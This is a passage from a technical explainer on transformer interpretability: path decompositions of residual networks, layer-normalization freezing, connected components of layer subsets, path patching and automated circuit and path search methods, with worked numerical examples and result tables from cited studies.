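| Block scale λ | Normalization | 10 blocks | 100 blocks | 1,000 blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 90.0% | 89.0% | 88.3% |
| 1 | No | 85.2% | Training failed | Training failed |
| 1/√n | No | 88.0% | 89.0% | 86.8% |
| 1/n | No | 87.9% | 87.5% | 81.5% |

Scaling the blocks down makes very deep networks trainable without normalization, as the theorem predicts. The researchers suggest that 1/√n gave better results than 1/n because 1/n suppresses the higher terms too strongly. However, a larger λ also strengthens the terms that involve only one block, so the experiment doesn't show that interactions between blocks caused the improvement.

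The count also doesn't show that the extra terms work like the members of an ensemble. With normalization or with λ = 1/√n, going from 10 to 100 blocks raised accuracy by about one percentage point in one case and lowered it by about one point in the other. The networks with 1,000 blocks were also narrower, so they aren't directly comparable. Dherin and Munn leave transformers to future work. Everett observes that many leading language models keep the scale at 1, where the higher terms aren't guaranteed to be small.

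Normalization also changes the balance between short and long paths. Everett found that in untrained networks that normalize each block's input but not the stream, the stream grows with depth while each block's output stays about the same size. Later blocks therefore contribute a smaller share of the derivative, which shifts weight towards shorter paths.

### What freezing layer normalization assumes

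Sums over paths in real transformers also rely on freezing the divisor in layer normalization at its recorded value, which *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning* (2024) describes as common practice in interpretability work. With the divisor frozen, the paths' contributions add up exactly to the recorded logits, but a path's contribution equals the effect of removing it only if the removal wouldn't have changed the divisor.

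A stream with two entries shows the difference. Head A writes (3, 0) and head B writes (0, 4), so the stream is (3, 4). Suppose that normalization ignores the mean and divides the stream by its length, 5, and that the result, (0.6, 0.8), gives the two logits. With the divisor frozen, head A contributes (0.6, 0). Without head A, the stream would be (0, 4), its length 4, and the logits (0, 1). Removing head A therefore lowers the first logit by 0.6 and raises the second by 0.2. The frozen version misses the second change, which comes entirely from the divisor.

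*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer et al., 2025) measured the size of this error in GPT-2 small. It compared each attention head's direct logit attribution with the change in the correct token's logit after subtracting the head's output from the final stream and recomputing the divisor. Across 1,000 text sequences, the average gap was 49% of the average direct effect (95% confidence interval: 30–66%).

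The error may be smaller for the difference between two logits, which researchers often study instead, because a new divisor rescales all the logits by the same factor. If two logits are −100 and −98, a 1% change in scale moves each by about 1 but changes their difference by 0.02.

Baroni and colleagues also made the normalizations linear by replacing each one's divisor with a constant. They did this one normalization at a time and trained the model a little further after each replacement, because replacing all the divisors at once ruined the model. The gradual method worked for all four sizes of GPT-2, up to 1.5 billion parameters, and raised the loss by about 0.03 to 0.1 on a filtered test set. In the resulting version of GPT-2 small, direct logit attribution matched the true direct effect exactly. The new models are similar but not identical to the originals, so a circuit found in one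 may not be present in the other.

Removing normalization didn't fix every approximation. Attribution patching uses gradients to estimate the result of patching, as a first-order Taylor series. Researchers had often blamed normalization for the method's errors, but on 480 two-name prompts, the estimates were no more accurate in the model without normalization. The remaining error must come from other nonlinear parts, such as the attention softmax and the MLPs.

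Some neurons act almost entirely through the divisor. GPT-2 Medium has "confidence neurons" in its last MLP, which write large vectors that affect all the logits about equally. They hardly change which token has the highest logit, but they enlarge the stream and therefore the divisor. This shrinks the differences between logits and makes the model less confident. When Baroni and colleagues replaced the activations of three such neurons with their averages, the loss rose in the original model but didn't change in the version without normalization. An analysis with a frozen divisor would show little effect from these neurons on the differences between logits, even though they change the model's confidence.

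## Isolating what a set of layers computes only together

In the squaring example, part of what layer 2 writes exists only because layer 1 ran first, and the rules for dividing credit assign that part differently. Kim and Lim measure it as a separate quantity instead of dividing it. They call this quantity the connected component and define it for any number of layers.

### Switching layers off in every combination

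The method runs a set of layers in every possible combination. A layer that is switched off passes the stream on unchanged, and the remaining layers run in their usual order. Write F(12) for the stream after layers 1 and 2, F(1) and F(2) for the stream when only one of them runs, and h for the untouched input. The connected component of the pair is

U(12) = F(12) − F(1) − F(2) + h

Since F(12) is h + g₁(h) + g₂(h + g₁(h)), most of this cancels and leaves

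U(12) = g₂(h + g₁(h)) − g₂(h)

This is the change that layer 1 causes in layer 2's output. In the squaring example it is 6 − 2 − 2 + 1 = 3, because layer 2 writes 4 when layer 1 runs first and 1 when it doesn't.

For three layers, the formula is

U(123) = F(123) − F(12) − F(13) − F(23) + F(1) + F(2) + F(3) − h

Each layer's individual effect appears once in F(123) and again in two of the pairs, so subtracting the pairs removes it once too often. The formula therefore adds the single-layer results back, and the last term makes the copies of the input cancel. For a set T of any size, the sum runs over all its subsets S:

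U(T) = Σ (−1)^(|T| − |S|) · F(S)

where |T| and |S| are the numbers of layers. Every subset without the last layer has a partner that includes it, and the two results differ by what the last layer writes. The three-layer formula can therefore also be written as

U(123) = g₃(F(12)) − g₃(F(1)) − g₃(F(2)) + g₃(h)

So the connected component always consists of outputs of the last layer, computed from different inputs.

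### The link to paths

If the layers are linear, the connected component equals the path that enters every layer in the set. Let layer i turn the stream h into (I + G_i)h. The alternating sum compares the result with and without each layer, and in a linear network these differences can be taken one layer at a time:

U(T) = ((I + G_k) − I) ··· ((I + G₁) − I) h = G_k ··· G₁ h

Multiplying out the outer brackets confirms the first step. Taking I + G_i from a bracket keeps layer i and taking −I switches it off, so each product is one F(S), with a minus sign for every missing layer. Their sum is U(T) by definition. In the earlier example, where the three layers write 1, 2 and 3 times what they read, the eight runs give 24 − 6 − 8 − 12 + 2 + 3 + 4 − 1 = 6, which is 1 · 2 · 3.

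These paths run through whole layers. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) released the Pythia language models with checkpoints from throughout training. In these models, a layer's attention block and MLP read the same input, so a path through k layers has length k rather than anything from k to 2k.

The connected component is one way to extend path terms to nonlinear layers. Another is to feed layer 2 only layer 1's output. This also gives the right path term in a linear network, but in the squaring example it gives 1, whereas the connected component is 3. The advantage of connected components is that those of all subsets of layers, including the empty one, sum exactly to the full output, as Yan, Chen and colleagues (2026) prove in *Do ResNets Route?*. In the squaring example, the input contributes 1, each layer alone 1, and the pair 3, for a total of 6.

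With nonlinear layers, however, the number of layers in the set can exceed the number of sequential steps. Suppose layers 1 and 2 each write 1 regardless of input, and layer 3 writes ReLU(x − 1.5), where x is the sum of the first two layers' outputs. Layer 3 writes 0.5 if both earlier layers run and 0 otherwise, so U(123) is 0.5. But layer 2 uses nothing from layer 1, so no information passes through more than two layers in a row. Similarly, a large component of order 6 shows that an effect needs six layers, but those layers may not form a chain of six steps.

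### Growth during pretraining

Layers may write larger vectors as training proceeds, which would enlarge the connected components even if the layers depended on each other no more than before. Kim and Lim therefore divide the size of U(T) by the size of what the last layer writes when all the others run. The result is 3/4 = 0.75 in the squaring example and 6/18 = 0.33 in the linear one. This ratio can exceed 1, so it isn't a share. For example, if a layer writes 3 without an earlier layer and 1 with it, the component is −2 and the ratio is 2.

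Kim and Lim measured this ratio on Wikipedia text for sets of two to six adjacent layers in seven models. The table gives the average at the first and last checkpoints they used.

| Model | Layers | Order 2 | Order 4 | Order 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 24 | 0.35 → 0.62 | 0.06 → 0.58 | 0.02 → 0.98 |
| Pythia-1B | 16 | 0.43 → 0.69 | 0.12 → 0.79 | 0.06 → 1.38 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 24 | 0.35 → 0.58 | 0.06 → 0.60 | 0.02 → 1.23 |
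| Pythia-2.8B | 32 | 0.30 → 0.55 | 0.05 → 0.51 | 0.02 → 0.81 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 32 | 0.30 → 0.54 | 0.05 → 0.66 | 0.02 → 1.40 |
| OLMo-1B | 16 | 0.39 → 0.80 | 0.12 → 0.79 | 0.07 → 1.08 |
| Amber-7B | 32 | 0.30 → 0.52 | 0.06 → 0.32 | 0.03 → 0.37 |

The ratio grew in all 35 combinations of model and order, by factors of 1.62 to 64.4. The largest factors are at order 6, where the starting values were tiny. In Pythia-1.4B, the growth began only after 2.1 billion tokens of training. The baselines for OLMo and Amber are their earliest released checkpoints. OLMo's was saved after 4 billion tokens of training, so its growth from initialization may be larger than the table shows. The Pythia measurements stop at step 64,000 of 143,000.

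The ratio doesn't correct for how much the earlier layers write, so larger updates alone could cause some of the growth. In a simple linear model where every layer writes a times the number it reads, the ratio at order k is (a/(1 + a))^(k − 1), so the order-2 value determines all the others. For Pythia-410M at initialization, the order-2 value is 0.35, from which the linear model predicts 0.12 at order 3 and 0.04 at order 4, close to the measured 0.14 and 0.06. After training, the order-2 value is 0.62, from which it predicts 0.24 at order 4 and 0.09 at order 6, but the measured values are 0.58 and 0.98. Larger updates could therefore explain much of the change at order 2, but not the change at high orders.

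The high-order components may also be large because a trained layer can respond erratically to streams it never received in training. At order 6, the component combines 32 outputs of the last layer, and 31 of them are computed with at least one earlier layer missing. If the 32 outputs were equally large but pointed in unrelated directions, their sum would be about √32 ≈ 5.7 times the size of one, even without any organized computation across six layers.

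Massive activations, a few entries of the stream that become enormous in trained models, could have this effect. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 they appear abruptly in layer 2 and stay nearly constant until layer 30. Gallego-Feliciano (2025), in *Hidden Dynamics of Massive Activations in Transformer Training*, found that Pythia models also develop them during training. Switching off the layer that creates such an entry would change the normalization divisor in every later layer. Kim and Lim average over token positions and don't separate out this effect.

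The measurements also cover few of the possible sets. A 32-layer model has 906,192 sets of six layers, but only 27 of them consist of adjacent layers. Measuring a set of six takes 2⁶ = 64 runs, and measuring all 32 layers as one set would take more than four billion.

### Deleting the joint component

To test whether the connected component matters for prediction, Kim and Lim removed it from a running model:

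1. Record the stream as it enters the first layer of the set.
2. Run all the subsets from that point and compute U(T).
3. Subtract U(T) from the stream just after the last layer of the set, and let the rest of the model run.
4. For comparison, subtract a random vector of the same size at the same place.

In a linear network, step 3 removes exactly the paths that enter every layer in the set. In the three-layer example, the total would drop from 24 to 18, which is the sum for paths of length 0 to 2.

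They measured the damage in perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss and is roughly the number of tokens the model spreads its probability over. Each cell shows the factor by which perplexity rose after deleting the component, followed by the factor after subtracting the random vector.

| Model | Normal perplexity | Order 3 | Order 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 34.7 | 8.2 / 2.8 | 6.4 / 5.9 |
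| Pythia-1B | 30.4 | 5.7 / 3.3 | 7.2 / 3.2 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 26.1 | 52.5 / 3.1 | 35.1 / 2.5 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 22.0 | 21.6 / 1.24 | 167 / 3.9 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 19.3 | 809 / 2.0 | 1,472 / 162 |
| OLMo-1B | 24.4 | 2.5 / 1.9 | 3.9 / 3.6 |
| Amber-7B | 11.0 | 1.8 / 1.05 | 2.7 / 1.09 |

Deleting the component did more damage in all 35 combinations. The margin was sometimes narrow, as in Amber-7B at order 4, where the factors were 1.1 and 1.04.

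A random vector is a weak control because models are far more sensitive to some directions than to others. In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) found that models were up to about 70 times as sensitive to the most sensitive directions as to the least. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) found that random directions did the least harm and directions in which the stream naturally varies a lot did the most. The connected component is built from real layer outputs, so it probably lies in sensitive directions whether or not it carries joint computation. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim use differences between real activations as a stricter control, and *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024) had already proposed similar baselines. Subtracting the connected component of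 a different text would be a fairer comparison.

The damage is also suspiciously large. Deleting the order-3 component, which is only part of one layer's output, raised Pythia-6.9B's perplexity to about 15,600. Kim and Lim also removed three whole consecutive layers from the same model, and this did less harm, raising perplexity to between 35 and 4,859 in the four blocks they report.

A likely reason is that the subtraction leaves a residual stream unlike any the later layers received in training. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) found in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that several common interventions produce such states. Some are harmless because the difference doesn't affect later layers, but others activate pathways that are inactive in normal use. The deletion test shows that the connected component is not negligible, but the perplexity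 factors don't measure how much of the model's ability depends on it.

### Every combination of blocks in an image network

Yan and colleagues applied the same alternating sum to two image classifiers, ResNet-18 and ResNet-34. These have 8 and 16 residual blocks, few enough to run all 256 combinations of blocks for the smaller network and all 65,536 for the larger. The comparison with language models is indirect because the researchers measured the components in the final logits, which include the effects of all later blocks, and studied only fully trained networks.

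The connected components added up to the full logits to within rounding error, but the outputs of the reduced networks can't be combined this way. For ResNet-18, their sum was 79 times too large, and their average had the same top class as the full network's output for only 0.6% of images. Each reduced network contains many paths, so adding the outputs counts the shared paths repeatedly.

To see which orders matter, Yan and colleagues summed the squared sizes of the components at each order. The sum peaked at order 5 in ResNet-18 and order 10 in ResNet-34. Orders 1 to 3 together made up 14% of the total across all orders in ResNet-18 and 0.1% in ResNet-34. The largest components varied between images, and images of the same class shared more of them than images of different classes. Yan and colleagues call this implicit routing, although every block runs for every image.

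Large high-order components can come from blocks that replace one another, so a peak at a high order doesn't imply that the network needs many blocks to get the answer. Suppose eight blocks all do the same job, so that the output is 1 if any of them runs and 0 if none does. Each single block has a component of 1, each pair has 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1, each set of three has 1 again, and so on. All 255 components have size 1, and the total peaks at order 4 because there are more sets of four than of any other size, even though one block is enough to get the answer. ResNet-18 isn't this redundant, since its average squared component for the predicted class is 32 times larger at order 8 than at order 1.

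Yan and colleagues also multiplied every block's update by a number λ. They prove that, for small λ in a smooth network, a component of order k shrinks at least as fast as λ^k, because it equals an integral of the output's k-fold derivative as the k blocks are gradually switched on, and each differentiation adds a factor of λ. *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (Khemais, 2026) derives a similar double integral for weight changes in two layers. Lowering λ can produce a network dominated by low orders, but that network no longer behaves like the original. In ResNet-18, the average order fell from 5.0 to 1.1 as λ went from 1 to 0.1, but even at λ = 0.5, where the average order was still 4.3, only 5% of the predictions stayed the same.

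### Heads that cooperate and heads that stand in

The method of Kim and Lim treats each layer as a unit, although a layer of Pythia-6.9B contains 32 heads and an MLP. It also measures only the size of the connected component, so it can't distinguish a layer that needs an earlier layer from one that backs it up. The component is 1 if layer 2 writes 1 only when layer 1 has run, and −1 if layer 2 writes 1 only when layer 1 hasn't run.

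Studies of individual heads in GPT-2 small have found both kinds, on prompts where the model must choose between two names. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* uses the same alternating sum for heads, but patches them instead of switching them off. It examined 36 pairs in which one head detects a repeated name or tracks its position and the other uses that information. In every pair, each head had less effect once the other was ablated. Head 2 in layer 10 behaved like a backup, with its effect growing from 0.05 to 0.31 when the heads that normally copy the right name were ablated.

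*The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) reports cooperation and redundancy separately. The same induction heads can cooperate with one group of heads and be redundant with another. They scored 0.383 for cooperation and 0.003 for redundancy when paired with heads that suppress the repeated name, but 0 for cooperation and 0.226 for redundancy when paired with heads that detect repetition.

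Backup heads can make joint effects large. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed three heads that copy the right name. That name's lead over the wrong one, initially 2.57, fell by only 0.28 because eight backup heads took over. Removing all eleven heads together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

Gong and colleagues also found a way to avoid running every subset. They measure a head's effect in the intact model and again after removing a chosen group. The difference is the sum of the interactions of every order between that head and members of the group. This takes two extra runs per candidate head, however large the group is, but it doesn't separate the interactions by order. On the name prompts, ranking heads by how much their effect grew placed a known backup above another head 94% of the time. The best method that used only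 the intact model did so 67% of the time.

Interactions also occur between layers that aren't neighbours. Khemais measured interactions between a head and an MLP in different layers of the language model Qwen2.5-1.5B and found a nonzero interaction in three of five name prompts. The sample is small, but adjacent windows can miss this kind of interaction.

### How joint computation and accurate short paths can coexist

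These results seem to conflict with the view that a transformer is an ensemble of shallow networks, but the Pythia family provides evidence for both. Lad and colleagues deleted layers from Pythia models one at a time and found that, for most layers, the model kept most of its top predictions. Kim and Lim found large connected components in the same family.

One reason is that deleting a layer leaves most combinations of layers intact. In a 24-layer model, 92% of the pairs and 75% of the sets of six remain. If the model still works after the deletion, it doesn't depend on every layer, but the remaining layers may still depend heavily on one another.

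The two kinds of study also treat attention differently. In the "Humpty Dumpty" example, freezing attention assigns all 9.48 of the induction head's contribution to a path of length 1. Kim and Lim's method lets the attention weights change when it switches off a layer, so it credits the pair with the 6.98 that depends on the earlier head. The length-1 path is accurate because the joint computation has already determined where the induction head attends.

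Perplexity can also reveal joint computation that accuracy misses. Suppose the short paths always give the right token a logit lead of 3 over its only competitor, and joint computation changes that lead by −2 on some inputs and +2 on others. The right token ranks first with or without joint computation, so accuracy is 100% either way. But the short paths alone always give it a probability of 95%, while adding joint computation makes that 73% on some inputs and 99% on others, which a test based on perplexity would detect.

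## Patching or removing a single path

Switching off whole layers shows their combined contribution. Circuit analysis usually needs a narrower test, such as whether a head matters because of its effect on one particular MLP. To test this, the researcher changes the head's contribution to that MLP's input and holds everything else fixed.

### Nodes, edges and paths

Patching can act on a node, an edge or a path, which differ in how far the change can spread. In the earlier three-layer linear model, the layers write 1, 2 and 3 times what they read, and the logit is 24. A node patch on layer 1 replaces its output everywhere it is read, so the outputs of both later layers change. An edge patch from layer 1 to layer 2 replaces that output only in layer 2's input. Layer 3 and the logits still receive layer 1's real output, but they also receive layer 2's changed output. A path patch also limits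 where layer 2's changed output goes. If only the logits receive it, layer 3's input stays the same.

With zero as the replacement value, the results are:

| Patch | Paths removed, by the layers they enter | Their contributions | Logit afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Node: layer 1 | 1; 1 and 2; 1 and 3; 1, 2 and 3 | 1 + 2 + 3 + 6 = 12 | 12 |
| Edge: layer 1 to layer 2 | 1 and 2; 1, 2 and 3 | 2 + 6 = 8 | 16 |
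| Path: layer 1, layer 2, logits | 1 and 2 | 2 | 22 |

The node patch mixes paths of lengths 1 to 3, the edge patch mixes lengths 2 and 3, and only the path patch isolates one length.

Many papers use "path patching" for a simpler operation that still mixes paths of different lengths. *A Circuit for Plural Reference* (2026) patches each component in two ways. The first lets all later components change in response, and the paper calls the result the indirect effect (the total effect, in the component-centred sense). The second, which the paper calls path patching, restores all later components to their original values and gives the direct effect.

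Another common test is to block a later component. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) measures how much of a neuron's effect runs through one head by intervening on the neuron twice, the second time holding the head at its original value, and subtracting the second effect from the first. In the three-layer model, removing layer 1 has an effect of 12 if layer 2 can change and 4 if it is held fixed. The difference of 8 comes from all the paths that pass through both layers, whatever their length.

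### The path patching procedure

Kevin Wang and colleagues introduced path patching in 2022 to test whether one head influences the queries, keys or values of another. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended it to any set of paths from input to output. They explain it on a network with two layers and skip connections, whose output is

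x + f₁(x) + f₂(x + f₁(x))

The input x appears four times, once for each path. The procedure gives each appearance its own value:

x₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂ + f₁(x₃))

1. Wherever several parts of the network read the same component, give each reader its own copy of that component and of everything before it. Continue until every path has its own copy of the input.
2. Choose the paths that supposedly matter, and feed the real text to their copies.
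3. Feed a different, counterfactual text to all the other copies.
4. Compare the output with the model's normal output. If the chosen paths are enough to produce the behaviour, the output should hardly change.

In the squaring example, where the output is 6, we can test the claim that layer 2 makes no use of layer 1's output. If the claim is true, the path through both layers is unimportant, so setting x₃ to a counterfactual value of 3 should not change the output. But the output becomes 1 + 1 + (1 + 3)² = 18, which refutes the claim. The intervention works with nonlinear layers because the copies run the real functions.

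Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues point out that their patched output is a deterministic version of the path-specific effect, which Judea Pearl described in work on causal inference that predates transformers. A path-specific effect is the result of changing a cause only along chosen routes. For example, a medical researcher might ask how a drug would affect recovery through blood pressure alone, with every other route behaving as if the patient had not taken it.

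### Testing the standard account of induction

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used the procedure to test the minimal account of induction heads, in which the query and the copied value come directly from the token embeddings and the key comes from a previous-token head. Their model had two layers of eight heads each and no MLPs. They fed counterfactual text to every path through two induction heads except those in the account, and measured how much the loss changed on each token of ordinary web text. They scored the result on a scale where 100% means no change on any token and 0% means as much change as treating the two heads as irrelevant, which is 0.702 on average.

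| Paths that carry the real text | Share explained |
|---|---|
| Minimal account | 28.2% |
| Adding first-layer heads, limited to the tokens the account names | 48.6% |
| Widening queries and keys to a window of three tokens | 55.2% |
| Adding paths into one head's keys from the attended token itself | 73.5% |

The first refinement adds longer paths into the values. When the copied token travels only along the direct path, of length 1, the test of the values alone gives 64.1%. Adding paths of length 2 through first-layer heads raises this to 86.2%. Some of these heads attend largely to their own position, so they write a transformed version of the current token into the stream, and the induction heads apparently use that too. The last refinement came from inspecting the tokens the account explained badly, which showed that one of the heads also copies words that tend to recur in a text, whatever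 came before them.

The result of any patch depends on the counterfactual. In GPT-2 small, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues studied prompts that end in a number and a hyphen, which the model completes with another number 88.1% of the time. Adding noise to the number read by one head lowered this rate to 82.5%, and doing the same for a second head lowered it to 83.9%. Substituting a different number left the rate at about 88%. The heads may detect that a number is present without detecting which one, and substituting another number can't reveal that role because a number is still present.

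### Dividing an attention layer's effect

An attention layer's output reaches the logits both directly and through the MLP that follows, and path patching can separate these routes. Researchers did this in a two-layer language model for one learned feature of the last attention layer. The feature is active where "board" should come next because "board" followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. They first removed the feature only from the direct route to the logits, then only from the last MLP's input.

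Removing the feature from the direct route raised the loss more often and by larger amounts than removing it from the MLP route. Tokens where "board" was the right answer accounted for 84% of the increase on the direct route and 55% on the MLP route. The feature therefore promotes "board" mainly through the direct route, and the MLP appears to use it partly for other predictions.

Testing routes separately can also miss an effect they share. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) traces how Gemma-3-27B prepares a rhyme, using path patching to isolate a route from an earlier token through chosen heads to the line break and on to the output. Patching any single head at the line break had no measurable effect, but patching five heads together switched the rhyme in 46% of completions, about three-quarters of the effect of replacing the whole residual stream there.

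A hypothesis can also pass the test while leaving out paths that matter. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues give the example of a majority vote among identical voters. Any set of more than half the voters determines the result, so a hypothesis that names only those voters passes perfectly. Passing shows that the named paths are sufficient on the tested texts, but other paths may have the same effect, and the test may miss a group of unnamed paths whose effects cancel.

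### Searching edge by edge

Path patching tests an existing hypothesis. Testing every path is possible only for short paths. GPT-2 small has 156 paths of length 1, 11,298 of length 2 and 503,932 of length 3, even without counting token positions separately. Most automatic methods therefore test edges, whose number grows only with the square of the number of components.

*Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) describes circuit discovery as keeping the edges whose disruption makes the model worse at a task. The best-known method, ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery), works backwards from the logits. It replaces what one edge carries with the value from a counterfactual text, and deletes the edge if the output hardly changes. Edge attribution patching saves time by estimating the effects of all edges from gradients:

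edge score = (sender's counterfactual output − sender's normal output) · gradient at the receiver's input

A more accurate variant averages the gradient over several points between the two inputs, at the price of one backward pass for each point.

An edge's score covers every path that uses the edge, so a list of strong edges doesn't show which complete paths are strong. *MINAR* (2026), which studies networks trained to carry out algorithms, reports that the highest-scoring edges often form disconnected pieces. It builds circuits only from complete input-to-output paths, but still scores the edges one by one.

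Researchers often judge these methods by whether they find the circuit that Wang and colleagues mapped by hand in GPT-2 small. The circuit completes the earlier sentence about Mary and John with "Mary", the indirect object. It has 26 heads in seven groups. Some heads detect that "John" occurs twice, and a second group reads this information through its values. The second group then changes the queries of the "name mover" heads so that they attend less to the repeated name and copy "Mary" to the output.

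Agreement with the known, hand-mapped circuit is an imperfect test of a discovery method. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) ran several discovery methods repeatedly and found multiple good circuits for the same task, with little overlap between them. A method that misses an edge of the hand-mapped circuit may have found another circuit that works.

### Following a change along one path

Brunello, Cerutti and colleagues (2025), in *IPE*, search for whole paths. Their method, Isolating Path Effects, calculates how a change at the start of a path alters the message that each component on it passes to the next. For a path that starts at a and continues through b and c:

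1. Compute the change at a. To ablate the path, use Δm_a = −f_a(x_a), which removes a's message. To patch it, use Δm_a = f_a(x′_a) − f_a(x_a), where x′_a comes from a counterfactual text.
2. Add this change to what b normally reads, run b again, and subtract its normal output: Δm_b = f_b(x_b + Δm_a) − f_b(x_b).
3. Do the same at c: Δm_c = f_c(x_c + Δm_b) − f_c(x_c).
4. Add the last change to the final stream and compute the logits.

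In the squaring example, take the path from the input through both layers. Removing the input's message gives a change of −1, which layer 1 passes on. Layer 2 normally reads 2 and writes 4, but now reads 1 and writes 1, so its change is −3, and the output falls from 6 to 3. Path patching gives the same answer if it replaces the input on this one path with zero, but the new procedure has the advantage of rerunning only the components on the path. Like other removal scores, its scores can count a joint effect more than once.

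To find paths worth testing, Brunello and colleagues search backwards, adding one edge at a time:

1. List every component that writes to the final stream, and remove each one's output from that stream alone.
2. Keep those whose removal has an effect above a threshold.
3. For each one kept, list the earlier components that feed it. Test each two-component ending by the same calculation, and again keep those above the threshold.
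4. Continue until the paths reach the embedding or no extension passes.

They count edges, so their length-1 path is the direct path, which has length 0 here. They also tried to search forwards from the embedding. The beginning of a path can continue in many ways, so measuring its effect requires a full run of the rest of the model. Estimating the effect from gradients worked badly in the early layers, where the search's first decisions occur.

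### Results on GPT-2 and Qwen

On the indirect-object task, the search recovered 97.5% of the nodes and 47.6% of the edges of the known circuit in GPT-2 small. The node figure doesn't count the extra nodes that the search included, so a circuit containing the entire model would score 100%. Brunello and colleagues found that lowering the threshold adds nodes both inside and outside the known circuit.

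A public benchmark gives a stricter test. In the comparison by Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, each method supplies circuits of nine sizes, from 0.1% to 50% of the model's graph. The benchmark patches everything outside the circuit with counterfactual values and measures

faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(empty circuit)) / (m(full model) − m(empty circuit))

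where m is the logit lead of the right answer over the counterfactual one. The final score is the area under the curve of faithfulness against circuit size. Faithfulness can exceed 1, because a circuit may leave out components that work against the right answer. On the indirect-object task, the scores were:

| Method | GPT-2 small | Qwen-2.5 (0.5 billion parameters) |
|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.25 | 0.28 |
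| Isolating Path Effects, ablation | 0.72 | 0.42 |
| Isolating Path Effects, counterfactual | 2.24 | 0.35 |
| Patching each edge | 2.30 | 1.21 |
| Averaged gradient estimate for edges | 1.85 | 1.63 |
| Combination of four edge methods | 2.43 | 1.88 |

The counterfactual version nearly matched the best methods on GPT-2 but was barely better than chance on Qwen. Brunello and colleagues suspect that the search found too few edges for a model of that size. Qwen has 24 layers of 14 heads, so it has 30^24 paths, or about 3 × 10^35, compared with about 10^17 for GPT-2 small. A lower threshold would find more paths, but in GPT-2 the number of paths to examine grew exponentially as the threshold fell.

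The benchmark doesn't score paths, so Brunello and colleagues gave each edge the sum of the scores of all the complete paths that use it. The resulting circuits also contain paths that the search never tested but whose edges all appear on other paths. The 2.24 result therefore shows that path scores can produce a good ranking of edges, but it doesn't confirm the scores of individual paths.

### How the search loses long paths

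To save time, the search drops all paths that share an ending once that ending's effect falls below the threshold. This is safe only if a complete path never has a larger effect than its last part. But an ending's effect combines the effects of all the paths that share it, and these can cancel, so the search can miss a path with a large effect.

Suppose two late components, C and D, each copy their input to the logit, and the threshold is 0.5. C reads 5 from an earlier component, A, and −5 from another, B. D reads 1 from the embedding.

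| Ending | Effect of removing it | Decision | Strongest complete path behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| C, logits | 0 | Dropped | 5, through A and C |
| D, logits | 1 | Kept | 1, through D |

The search returns the path of size 1 and never tests the path of size 5. Brunello and colleagues used a version that keeps only positive contributions to examine thresholds on GPT-2. That version can miss a path even when the effects don't cancel exactly. If B contributed −6, C's net effect would be −1, and the search would drop C because its effect has the wrong sign.

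Long paths are the most likely to be discarded. A path of length 1 has to pass two tests, one for its component and one for the complete path, while a path of length 6 has to pass seven. If each test had an independent 80% chance of success, 64% of length-1 paths would survive but only 21% of length-6 paths. There are also many more long paths, so thousands of them could each fall just below the threshold and still matter as a group.

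Brunello and colleagues justify the rule by observing that longer paths tend to have less influence on the output. Their search can't test this, because it removes long paths for reasons other than their influence. If it returns mostly short paths, that may be due to the search as much as to the model.

### A search with a valid upper limit

A method from November 2026 avoids the problem by estimating the best single continuation instead of the combined effect of all continuations. Liu, Ganguli and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution*, change the input gradually from a baseline, such as a black image, to the real input. At each step they multiply the slopes along a path, and then they add up the results:

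path contribution = (input − baseline) · ∫₀¹ (product of the slopes along the path) dt

Here t runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real input. In the squaring example with a baseline of 0, layer 2's input is 2t, so its slope is 4t, which averages 2. The four paths contribute 1, 1, 2 and 2, which add up to the output of 6. The sum always equals the change in output, but the shares depend on the baseline, and splitting layer 2's output equally is one of several possible rules.

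The search starts from the input. For every incomplete path, it calculates an upper limit on what any completion could contribute, using the largest product of slopes along a single continuation. Effects that cancel can't lower this limit, because the calculation never adds them together. The search always extends the path with the highest limit. When that path is already complete, no untested path can be stronger.

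Liu and colleagues ran this search on a laptop, using a 12-layer network of simple neurons with about 10^28 paths. The running time grew roughly in proportion to the number of paths they requested, but this scaling isn't guaranteed. For one fixed set of slopes, known algorithms find the strongest paths in polynomial time. The integral removes that guarantee because a path can be strong at one step and weak at the next.

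They also found real cases of the cancellation that causes errors in a threshold search. In a small network that classifies handwritten digits, one neuron was active on images of a 3 but contributed almost nothing to the logit for 3, because the large positive and negative contributions of its 16,384 paths to that logit nearly cancelled. In an image transformer, they grouped paths by whether each path passed through a head in each of two chosen blocks. When the blocks were the first and fifth, the paths through a head in both made a small net contribution, again because positive and negative contributions of similar size nearly cancelled. They didn't run the full path search on the image transformer or test language models.

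### Finding paths inside a pruned graph

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Skill Path*, limit the search by pruning edges first and looking for paths in what remains. Their aim is to find the paths that GPT-2 small uses for a general skill, such as induction, across many texts. The method has three stages:

1. **Decomposition.** Split each layer into 29 terms: the skip connection, each of the 12 heads, the MLP applied to the layer's input, the MLP applied to each head's output alone, two compensation terms and a bias.
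2. **Pruning.** Use ACDC or a similar method to remove edges that have little effect on the output.
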